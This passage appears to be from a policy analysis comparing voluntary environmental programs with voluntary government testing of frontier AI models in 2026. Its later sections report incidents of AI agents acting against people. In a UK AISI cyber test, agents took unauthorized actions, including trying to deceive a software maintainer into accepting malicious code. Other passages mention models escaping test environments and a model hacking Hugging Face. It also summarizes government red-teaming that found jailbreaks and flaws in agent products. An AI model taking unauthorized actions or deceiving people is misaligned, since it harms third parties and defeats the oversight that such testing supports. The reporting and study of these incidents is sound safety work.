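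It isn't clear that members were claiming credit for old reductions. Vidovic and Khanna found that members had cut their releases by more than non-members, on average, between 1988 and 1990, but members were also larger and had more to cut. After adjusting for size and other differences, Innes and Sam found weak evidence that companies with smaller earlier reductions were more likely to join.

*Inducing Pollution Prevention Adoption* examines companies' practices as well as their emissions. It finds that 33/50 members were 38% more likely than non-members to adopt practices that prevent pollution, which is some evidence that members changed their conduct. Together, the studies suggest that 33/50 probably had some effect on some members, but nobody has measured its size convincingly, even with a public database of emissions from members and non-members.

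### Responsible Care, where members graded themselves

The American chemical industry started a voluntary program, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Careful companies therefore suffered for the mistakes of careless ones and had a reason to want common standards. The shared reputation also let careless companies free ride on everyone else's improvements.

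According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the industry's trade association had about 180 members and required all of them to adopt Responsible Care. The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not say how much pollution a company had to cut. A company could meet the requirement for continuing reductions in waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent in the results, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association required no outside check and had never expelled a company for falling short.

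Many economists would predict that such a program will fail, because companies with poor records may join to hide among better ones, and any member may stop making an effort once it has the label. Other scholars think formal penalties are less necessary than this suggests. A chief executive whose company is lagging may be embarrassed in front of peers, and members can learn useful methods from each other or come to share higher standards.

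King and Lenox tested these predictions by comparing members with other chemical companies over several years. Members had not improved faster than non-members and may have improved more slowly, which supported the pessimists. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that many members were doing next to nothing, which canceled out the efforts of companies such as DuPont (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). The program added outside audits starting in 2002. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report had credited this research with directly helping to improve the program.

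### ISO 14001, where outsiders check

ISO 14001 is the main international standard for environmental management systems. Like Responsible Care, it covers how a company manages its effects on the environment and doesn't limit what the company may release. But to be certified, a company has to pay an outside auditor to confirm that its system meets the standard.

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied the results in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), using data on more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. They found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others did, even after accounting for each facility's past emissions and legal record and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. The "weak swords" of the title are the standard's limited penalties and monitoring, in which auditors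 check members but the public can't read the audits.

Audits may well be part of the reason ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care, since Performance Track members' management systems also had fewer problems after EPA required independent assessments. But chemical companies had to accept Responsible Care to stay in their trade association, while facilities with ISO 14001 had chosen to spend money on an audit. Managers who make that choice may be more committed in ways that no database records, and that could also explain some of the difference.

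### Early and late joiners

Climate Challenge was an agreement between the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry, under which power companies promised to reduce greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2000. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho found in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (2010) that companies that joined at the beginning were more likely to make real changes than those that joined later, which were more likely to take part in name only.

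Before joining, the early members had faced more political pressure in their home states, had closer ties to the industry's trade association and had invested more in environmental improvements than later ones. Companies that joined later could benefit from a reputation that others had earned. An average for all members hides the difference between the two groups, so a program can change what some companies do and still look ineffective overall.

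OpenAI and Anthropic joined American AI testing early, and the developers that signed in 2026 may give testers less. But in Climate Challenge, political pressure was strongest on the companies that joined first, while in AI, officials pressed Meta hardest after most of its competitors had signed. A developer that joins late under White House scrutiny may therefore find it harder to do nothing than a power company did in 1998.

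### Verification and sanctions

Two reviews have pooled the results of many studies, which helps because any one program may be unusual. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined nine studies from 1999 to 2007 and found disappointing results for members. In Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), Darnall partly blamed weak goals and said that specific, challenging goals lead to better performance.

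In a more recent and much larger review, *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024), Flankova, Tashman and colleagues combined 103 studies of 23 programs. They rated how rigorous each program's internal rules and mechanisms were, and found that this quality of governance determined whether members' environmental performance improved. Well-governed programs also improved members' financial performance, so strict rules need not be bad for business. However, better companies may prefer better-run programs, and pooling studies doesn't remove such selection effects from the original research.

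Strict rules can also affect who joins. Tashman, Flankova and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Firms Participate in Voluntary Environmental Programs?*, point out that a stricter program costs more to adopt but may also be more effective and more credible. The participation paradox emphasizes the cost, but a company that wants to prove something to its customers may prefer a program that is hard to get into, because a certificate that any company can get is unlikely to impress them.

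Governments often fail to collect the information needed to judge their own programs. Borck, Coglianese and Nash (2008), in *Environmental Leadership Programs*, studied 18 of the longest-running federal and state programs like Performance Track. The agencies had many reports from members, but generally in forms that nobody could add up or use to determine the program's effects. CAISI's count of its evaluations has a similar weakness.

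AI testing has the same advantage over Responsible Care and ISO 14001 as it has over Performance Track, because government staff examine the model itself. If a developer said it had fixed a flaw, CAISI could test the model again. But the testing carries no consequence for a developer that leaves the flaw alone.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear power industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body that inspects its members' plants. King and Lenox report that the institute has twice chosen to give its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered the plant to shut down. The institute had no power to close a plant, but its voluntary reviews had more force because members knew it could go to a regulator that did.

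## The threat of regulation and government pressure

A company may volunteer because it expects something worse if it refuses. Many economists think this is why polluters join serious voluntary programs, and it could also explain why AI developers accept testing without legal relief. The developers would benefit by avoiding a new law, though no program would list that as a benefit.

In the standard model, by Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, a regulator and a firm bargain over a voluntary measure. Both know that if they fail to agree, the legislature may pass a law. Let *p* be the probability of the law, L what it would cost the firm to comply, and V what the voluntary measure costs. The firm accepts if

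V ≤ p × L

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a law that would cost a developer $100 million. The expected cost is $30 million, so a voluntary measure that prevents the law is worthwhile if it costs the developer less than that. This is the participation condition again, with the avoided law as the benefit.

The $30 million figure assumes that volunteering eliminates the threat. If volunteering only lowers the chance of the law from 30% to 20%, it is worth $10 million. If it doesn't change the chance, it is worth nothing, unless the practice makes it cheaper to comply later. CAISI can't promise that Congress won't regulate them, so AI developers should consider the smaller figure.

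### Who gets the better of the bargain

The condition gives the most a firm would pay, but the firm may pay less. Suppose the law would cost $100 million because it would require 40 days of testing at $2.5 million a day. Voluntary testing would cost only $1.5 million a day, because the two sides can fit it around the developer's schedule. The government wants as many days of testing as possible.

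If the law has a 30% chance of passing, the government can expect 12 days of testing on average if talks fail, so it won't accept fewer. The developer will spend up to $30 million, enough for 20 days. They can agree on anything between 12 and 20 days.

| Chance of the law | Least the government accepts | Most the developer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 days | 20 days |
| 60% | 24 days | 40 days |

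If the law has a 30% chance of passing, a government that can make a final offer and stick to it gets 20 days. If the developer can do this instead, the government gets only 12. Doubling the chance to 60% raises these figures to 40 and 24 days. The law would require 40 days, so at 60% a government with all the bargaining power gets the full amount without passing the law.

Segerson and Miceli's working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), contains the same general results. Firms usually do more voluntarily when a law is more likely, and a sufficiently likely law can, but need not, lead to the best outcome for society. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, note that the voluntary result may still protect the environment less than the law would. Their warning is fair, but a government that can't count on the law passing should compare a voluntary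 offer with the 12 days it expects from it on average, not with 40.

The dispute over the June 2026 executive order, which ended with 30 days of access instead of 90, looked like this kind of bargaining. Companies have a good deal of bargaining power when their leaders can call the president directly. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says that David Sacks and other technology leaders reportedly called him before he delayed the signing.

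### Letting a rival do the work

A law usually binds a whole industry, so a company that helps to prevent it also protects competitors that did nothing. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut their total from 20 units to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if they don't meet that target voluntarily. Each firm's profit is $100 minus the square of its reduction, so cutting 2 units costs $4 and cutting 4 units costs $16. If only one firm volunteers, it must cut all 4 units itself to prevent the tax.

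| | Firm B volunteers | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A volunteers** | A earns $96, B earns $96 | A earns $84, B earns $100 |
| **Firm A stays out** | A earns $100, B earns $84 | Each earns $64 after tax |

If B volunteers, A prefers to stay out and earn $100, but if B stays out, A prefers to volunteer, because earning $84 is better than paying the tax. One firm therefore makes the whole cut and the other free rides. They meet the target, but at a cost of $16 instead of the $8 it would have cost if they had shared the cut. With a harder target of 12 units, a lone volunteer would earn only $36, the same as under the tax, so both firms may stay out and accept the tax.

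AI developers can't divide the work in this way, since testing one company's model reveals little about another's. They can still share the political benefit if Congress concludes that voluntary testing is working. But a holdout as conspicuous as Meta gives supporters of a law a good argument, and outsiders can't easily see how much testing each member accepts. Companies are therefore more likely to free ride by joining and accepting only shallow testing than by staying out.

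*A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) finds that when a regulator negotiates with several firms at once, the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the result. Similarly, the most stubborn AI developer may set the terms for all developers in a common framework. CAISI can avoid this by making a separate agreement with each developer.

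### Doing just enough to prevent a law

Companies can also act before anyone proposes a bargain. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how a modest voluntary effort can forestall a much stricter law. People who want the law have to spend time and money organizing and fighting for it. If companies have already made some of the improvements, the law would add less, and the fight may not be worth the trouble.

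Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this with data on toxic releases, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat. Releases fell more where membership was growing, as their theory predicts. But people who join conservation groups also complain to newspapers and organize boycotts, so companies may have cut releases for reasons other than fear of a law.

Lyon and Maxwell (2004) show in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* that companies may volunteer less when a law is more likely to pass. Consider a version of their model with invented dollar figures. A campaign for a law costs the campaigners a tenth of what the full law would be worth to them. If the law has a 15% chance of passing, they will campaign only if it would add more than two-thirds of its full value to what the industry already does, since 15% of two-thirds is a tenth. The industry can therefore prevent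 the campaign by voluntarily doing one-third of what the law would require. Complying with the full law would cost the industry $100 million, and the cost rises with the square of how much it does.

| Chance that a proposed law passes | Share of the law's demands needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of doing that | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 33% | $11m | $15m | Volunteer |
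| 50% | 80% | $64m | $50m | Wait |
| 90% | 89% | $79m | $90m | Volunteer |

The industry volunteers when a law is unlikely, because it can discourage campaigners cheaply, and when a law is almost certain, because it saves a little by doing slightly less than the law would demand. Between these extremes, it does nothing, because campaigners are hard to discourage and it has a decent chance of escaping the law.

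Companies also don't know exactly how much a campaign would cost its organizers, so they may do more than necessary as insurance. Lyon and Maxwell offer this as an explanation for why American companies were cutting greenhouse gases in the early 2000s, when the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. A group of 28 large companies had promised a 4% cut by 2006. AI developers are similarly volunteering under a president who opposes new rules.

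Lyon and Maxwell treat voluntary action as an investment that a company can't undo, such as a filter on a chimney. But an AI developer can later stop cooperating with testers, as Anthropic did in Britain with Mythos 5.1. People who want a law therefore have less reason to stop pushing for one in return for voluntary testing.

Developers can also fight a bill directly. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models the probability of a law as dependent on lobbying rather than fixed. If lobbying can reduce the threat more cheaply than testing, a company that cares only about avoiding the law will lobby.

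A government may choose a voluntary program because it cannot credibly threaten regulation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) shows that such programs can be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. A voluntary program is therefore poor evidence that companies fear a law.

### Evidence that pressure brought companies in

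Companies can feel pressure from inspectors enforcing existing law or from the prospect of a new law. Most of the evidence from 33/50, EPA's early program on toxic chemicals, concerns inspectors. Innes and Sam report that in 1989 and 1990, before the program began, inspectors made an average of 13.5 visits to each future member's facilities and 2.6 to each nonmember's. About 42% of the future members had faced an enforcement action, compared with 10% of the others. Members had almost seven times as many employees on average, but past enforcement still predicted joining after Innes and Sam adjusted for size.

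The study also found some evidence that the threat of new law encouraged companies to join 33/50. Companies with plants in states where the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had more members per person were more likely to join. A 1% increase in Sierra Club membership raised the estimated rate of joining by 1.4% to 2.4%, though the effect weakened as membership grew. This result depends on the statistical adjustments. In the raw averages, the companies that joined came from states with slightly lower Sierra Club membership than those that did not.

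Coglianese and Nash recount that EPA had already announced plans to regulate most of the 33/50 chemicals when it launched the program, so many of the companies also faced new rules. Some members may have joined to get credit for reductions they would soon have to make, with no hope of preventing the rules.

Mexico's Clean Industry Program offered two years without inspections to plants that hired auditors and corrected violations. It tended to attract larger, dirtier plants that regulators had already fined. After the two years, members were as likely to be fined as non-members, which might still be an improvement if they had started out worse.

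Performance Track is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. In interviews, managers in the five matched pairs described similar outside pressures, but this is limited evidence because Coglianese and Nash had matched the pairs on their legal records. The more interesting result is from the survey, where facilities that applied were no more likely than others to expect stringent regulation, but this also fits the theory better than it seems to.

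Performance Track required a clean legal record, which excluded many of the companies with the most to fear from inspectors, whereas 33/50 accepted any company that wrote a letter. Only 47% of Performance Track members held a major environmental permit in 2005, so about half were not heavily regulated. A manager who expected new rules had reason to join only if joining made the rules less likely or easier to meet, and one factory among hundreds of thousands could hardly affect whether Congress passed a law.

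A large AI developer has more influence than a Performance Track member had, because Congress could well judge voluntary testing by what five or six companies do. The threat of a new law should therefore matter more in AI than it did for Performance Track. The enforcement results are less applicable, since no American agency inspects frontier models the way EPA inspects factories.

In their 2016 review, Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programs work best when backed by the threat of mandatory rules. Their examples include agreements between Chile's government and its industries, whose results researchers credit to fairly strong environmental regulation and to clear deadlines, monitoring and penalties. But the improvements that studies attribute to voluntary programs are mostly small, so the threat of regulation may persuade a company to join without leading it to change much.

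### State laws

Developers can't prevent a law that a state has already passed, but such a law could still affect voluntary testing by giving them a new use for the results or making them pay for something similar. Three states have passed laws on frontier AI. The descriptions below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and, for the Illinois audits, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

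| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

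The California and New York laws probably make government testing slightly more attractive. A developer that must report serious incidents within days has more reason to find flaws before release, and it can mention the government's tests in the safety framework it has to publish. The fines are unlikely to add much incentive. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue.

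The Illinois law comes closer to making government testing redundant. From 2028 a developer will have to pay for an outside audit every year, and it may see little point in also being tested by the government. But an annual audit is a poor substitute for testing each new model before launch, and private auditors may not have the classified information that government testers use. None of the three laws requires a developer to give a government an unreleased model.

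A company that faces different duties in several states may prefer one federal law that overrides them. It might also hope that voluntary federal testing will persuade other states not to pass their own laws. But all three states legislated even though OpenAI and Anthropic had been in federal testing since 2024.

### Federal bills

Congress could require the testing that developers now volunteer for, but it doesn't look close to doing so. On 30 September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that progress in AI had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report, and that consensus was "elusive".

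An unlikely law can still be worth avoiding if it would be costly enough. Preventing a 5% chance of a $2 billion burden is worth up to $100 million, more than three times as much as preventing a 30% chance of a $100 million burden. Some current proposals would be burdensome. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

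Pending proposals like these make voluntary testing more attractive to any developer that thinks such testing will satisfy Congress. If one passed, it would make much of the voluntary testing redundant, although a developer used to government testers would find it easier to comply. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), a bill that Anthropic had been circulating would not require evaluators to have a license. If the law let developers choose their own evaluators, some might prefer a private firm to CAISI.

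Testing can also make a law more likely, because it may reveal that an AI model is more dangerous than anyone thought. The pollution models leave out this possibility, which doesn't arise when a factory installs a chimney filter. Mitchell reports that White House officials drafted the June order because they had become more aware of the risks from models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which had proved able to find major software vulnerabilities. A developer that volunteers only to avoid regulation therefore has a reason to keep the testing shallow.

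### The accord of 29 September

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use.
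- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this.

The accord initially had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported on 6 December that the companies had since agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. They set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

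Under the accord, companies choose and pay auditors to check whether their controls work, while the government testers at CAISI and UK AISI examine what the model itself can do. A company could meet every deadline in the accord without showing a model to the government. The participants also differ. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but didn't sign the accord, while Nvidia is one of the accord's six signatories but has no announced CAISI agreement.

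The accord could still weaken the case for government testing, because a reluctant developer can now argue that its auditor makes another inspection unnecessary. It could also help, because an internal safety team would give government testers someone to work with, and executives may find it harder to ignore a board committee that has heard about a serious flaw. Which effect is larger probably depends on how demanding the auditors are, and they have not yet reported.

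The accord makes good sense as a way to forestall a law. It came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models got out of test environments, and the companies could answer calls for legislation by promising similar measures. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". But the text also says it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters "this is a start". Companies that wanted only to prevent legislation might have avoided writing down measures that Congress could use as a draft law.

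### Pressure without a law

All the models so far involve a law that might pass. Officials can also pressure a developer to do something they have no legal power to demand. The developer may agree because those officials, or their colleagues, have other powers over it.

Several reports suggest that this happened after the June order, starting with the restricted launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 2 July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that the government was negotiating standards for when models are released and who gets access to them, at home and abroad. At the end of the month, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the framework was "truly voluntary" among the open questions.

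The GPT-5.6 case is good evidence of pressure because OpenAI publicly disliked the arrangement but accepted it anyway. The other cases are less clear. The Commerce Department used formal legal power to impose export controls on Anthropic's models, and it did so after a reported flaw, not a refusal to be tested. Meta eventually agreed to the new framework, possibly under pressure and possibly for its own reasons, and there are no reports that the government punished it for not agreeing sooner.

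A developer may weigh the risk of refusing a government request even if officials make no explicit threat. For example, if a two-week suspension would cost it $500 million, and it thinks refusing raises the chance of such a suspension by four percentage points, agreeing saves it an expected $20 million. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gave developers another reason to think that falling out with the government could be costly.

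This kind of pressure affects testing differently from the prospect of lawful regulation. A bill is public and usually applies to every company of a certain size, so a developer can read it and work out what would satisfy its supporters. Officials can change an informal request from month to month or direct it at a single company. The developer can't be sure that agreeing once will be enough, and it may hesitate to show testers a weakness if the same officials could later use it against the company.

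Informal pressure can also reduce testing, as when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until after an American review. Such pressure also depends on who is in office, since a new administration could drop the requests in a day but would need Congress to repeal a law.

Still, informal pressure has affected a release more visibly than any written agreement has. It held up GPT-5.6, which nothing in CAISI's announced agreements could have done. Someone who wants testing to affect releases may reasonably welcome the delay and still dislike the use of informal pressure.

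### Why developers ask for rules

Some developers are asking for regulation, which is odd if they volunteer for testing to avoid it. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to support an international effort on tools to slow automated AI development.

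Developers that ask for regulation may well mean it. A law that binds everyone would let a developer slow down without losing customers to its rivals, so a developer can consistently ask for one while it keeps racing. Amodei's proposal would also restrict Anthropic, which is among the companies closest to using a much stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic's six-week delay of its newest model is some evidence that it will accept a loss for safety. The employees who signed the letter also had less to gain from shaping a law than their employers did.

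There are also good reasons for suspicion. David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Economists have a related theory, in which a company supports strict rules because they hurt its competitors more. A large developer can afford evaluators and lawyers that a small one can't. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon called the sudden corporate enthusiasm for voluntary environmental protection "strange, if not downright suspicious".

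The bill Anthropic circulated gives the suspicious view some support. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A company that expects some law to pass has an interest in getting a milder one in place of a strict one, even if it sincerely wants a law.

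OpenAI has also acted with less caution than it publicly supports. Duball relays a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity for months before one of the models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Executives had reportedly pushed for faster testing.

Companies can make the same public statement out of sincerity or self-interest, so it is more useful to look at what they will commit to. A developer that wants binding rules could sign a contract today that lets government testers delay its releases. None of the agreements that NIST has announced includes such a term. The developer could reply that it wants a law because it would lose customers to its rivals if it bound itself alone. But it could avoid that problem by signing a contract that takes effect only when the other large developers sign too.

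## What developers learn from government testers

Developers may accept government testing because they learn something useful from it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have worked with government testers longest, both say they did. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025, describe what the testers found and how the companies responded.

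### What a government knows

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of something a government knows and a company doesn't. A developer wants its model to explain reactors to students and to refuse to help build a bomb, but much of the knowledge needed to tell the two apart is secret. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, and the Energy Department's laboratories on a classifier, a program that separates harmless conversations from worrying ones. Anthropic used it on real conversations with its Claude models and said that early data suggested it worked well. The company also planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so competitors that hadn't contributed might benefit too.

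Governments may also know who is trying to misuse AI and how. Anthropic credits officials with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and predicting how attackers will behave. But neither company's account gives an example of secret intelligence about a particular attacker leading to a change in a product, though any such example may well be secret too. The findings the companies describe seem to have come from skilled people with good access to the system, and a company could in principle hire such people itself.

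The government's secure facilities are harder to replace. A realistic test of weapons knowledge may be classified, so a developer that built a secure room and hired staff with security clearances would still need the government to supply the test. OpenAI argued that the federal government should lead the testing because frontier AI requires "technical expertise, resources, and access that no state can fully replicate". OpenAI was also arguing for a single national system at the time, which gave it a reason to play down what the states could do.

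A government can also compare several companies' models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests since November 2023, found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI also found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that overrides safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. The time its staff needed to find one had risen roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN (2025).

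A developer that tests only its own model can't tell whether safeguards that withstand several hours of attack are good compared with other companies'. Government testers presumably can't share a competitor's confidential results, but if they have got past several companies' safeguards, they can use what they learned to try more ideas on the next one.

### From handover to repair

In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and visit websites for a customer. OpenAI gave the testers early access, which they used to learn how the system fitted together. They later looked for weaknesses in the version that customers were already using.

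The CAISI team included experts in computer security and AI agents, and it used ChatGPT Agent itself to help search for flaws. It found two new ones. At first the testers thought an attacker couldn't exploit them because of OpenAI's other protections. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with a weakness in the AI itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. CAISI reported the flaws to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

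The two flaws that testers found in OpenAI's product seemed harmless at first, and the testers made the valuable finding by spending longer on them. The finding did not affect the release because the product was already out. Even if it had not been, the repair took only a day and would hardly have delayed the release.

British testers worked with OpenAI for longer on its safeguards against biological misuse, starting in May 2025 and continuing through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policies, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again.

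UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or by retraining its classifiers. It had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers could keep going where a real attacker would probably have been locked out. This made the search faster, but some of the flaws it found would have been very hard for a criminal to find, so fixing them was worth less to OpenAI than you would guess from the number of reports.

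### What changed, and who says so

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers to attack, some of them before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found several ways to get harmful requests past them. In one case, Anthropic decided a patch would not be enough and restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness.

The table lists the main documented findings and their effects.

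| Finding | What the developer changed | Effect on a release | Who reports the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent (CAISI, 2025) | Fixed both within one business day | None; the product was already out | OpenAI |
| More than a dozen weaknesses in biological safeguards (UK AISI, 2025) | Product, enforcement and classifiers | No delay mentioned | OpenAI |
| Ways past Anthropic's classifiers (CAISI and UK AISI, 2025) | Patches and a restructured system of safeguards | No delay mentioned | Anthropic |
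| Unauthorized actions by AI agents (UK AISI, 2026) | Containment and monitoring of tests | Next model released without British testing | eWeek, relaying Anthropic |

The developers are the main source for nearly all of this. NIST says that OpenAI and Anthropic made concrete security improvements because of CAISI's work, but it cites the companies' own blog posts as evidence. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the same two posts. OpenAI also reports that, in UK AISI's opinion, OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger. The companies and the institutes all benefit if their cooperation is seen as successful.

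The accounts are still fairly believable, because they are specific and include some embarrassing details. A company has little reason to invent a flaw that let strangers impersonate its customers. It's harder to know how much the repairs mattered. The 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a jailbreak is consistent with the companies' accounts, but they were also working on their safeguards on their own.

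None of these accounts says that a finding delayed a launch. The best-documented delay, that of GPT-5.6, followed a request from White House offices.

### An unwelcome discovery

In the British cyber tests of July 2026, AI agents acted against real people, a finding that neither developer would have wanted to publicize. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a security challenge. Agents took 19 unauthorized actions across ten of the runs. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

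Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of its 35 (3%). A developer can't easily make this comparison alone. However, the nine Mythos 5 runs weren't independent, so the gap is less informative than it looks. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind.

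The testers had also made mistakes. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. This may have encouraged it to look for other routes, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. UK AISI had not expected the agents to use their internet access against people, and only a general security alarm revealed the problem.

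eWeek reports that Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behavior, paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its containment and monitoring. In a later Anthropic simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that this doesn't predict behavior in the real world. It also doesn't show that the British finding caused the improvement.

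The finding probably affected Anthropic's official view of its risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from a misbehaving model from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about cyber evaluations. Those disclosures include incidents that Anthropic had found itself, so UK AISI's finding can explain only part of the change. Anthropic published the card on 1 September, the same day it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

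### Advice from regulators who can fine

Some British companies seek a regulator's advice even though it won't excuse them from obeying the law. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened a "sandbox" that gives organizations free help with making new products comply. Sixty-four organizations applied for the ten places in the first round. Participants did get some legal relief, in the form of a limited assurance that an accidental breach during the work would not lead immediately to enforcement.

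The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British finance, started AI Live Testing in 2025 for firms that are nearly ready to use an AI system with customers. The firms get technical and regulatory support but must still follow the authority's rules. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were among the first participants.

Applications to both schemes show that companies value official advice, but not whether the advice improved their products. The comparison with AI testing is also limited. A bank wants to know how its regulator interprets a rule, and nobody else can answer with the same authority, but CAISI has no rules to interpret. It can tell a developer that a safeguard fails, though anyone else who breaks the safeguard can tell the developer the same thing.

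### Private testers

Developers already pay contractors to try to break their safeguards. Anthropic's contractors included Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, though in four sessions it produced one with help from a weaker model. Another firm, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information for two.

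These firms can do much of what CAISI and UK AISI did in 2025. Anthropic says that input from outside evaluators contributes to its launch decisions, and it doesn't limit that role to governments. OpenAI's staff and outsiders also did more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards. A private tester works under contract, so the developer has more say over who learns of a serious flaw, which may also matter if the flaw later comes up in court.

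Private testing firms don't have access to government secrets, and they depend on income from the developers they test. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to bring in federally funded research centers would partly solve both problems. These centers already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess.

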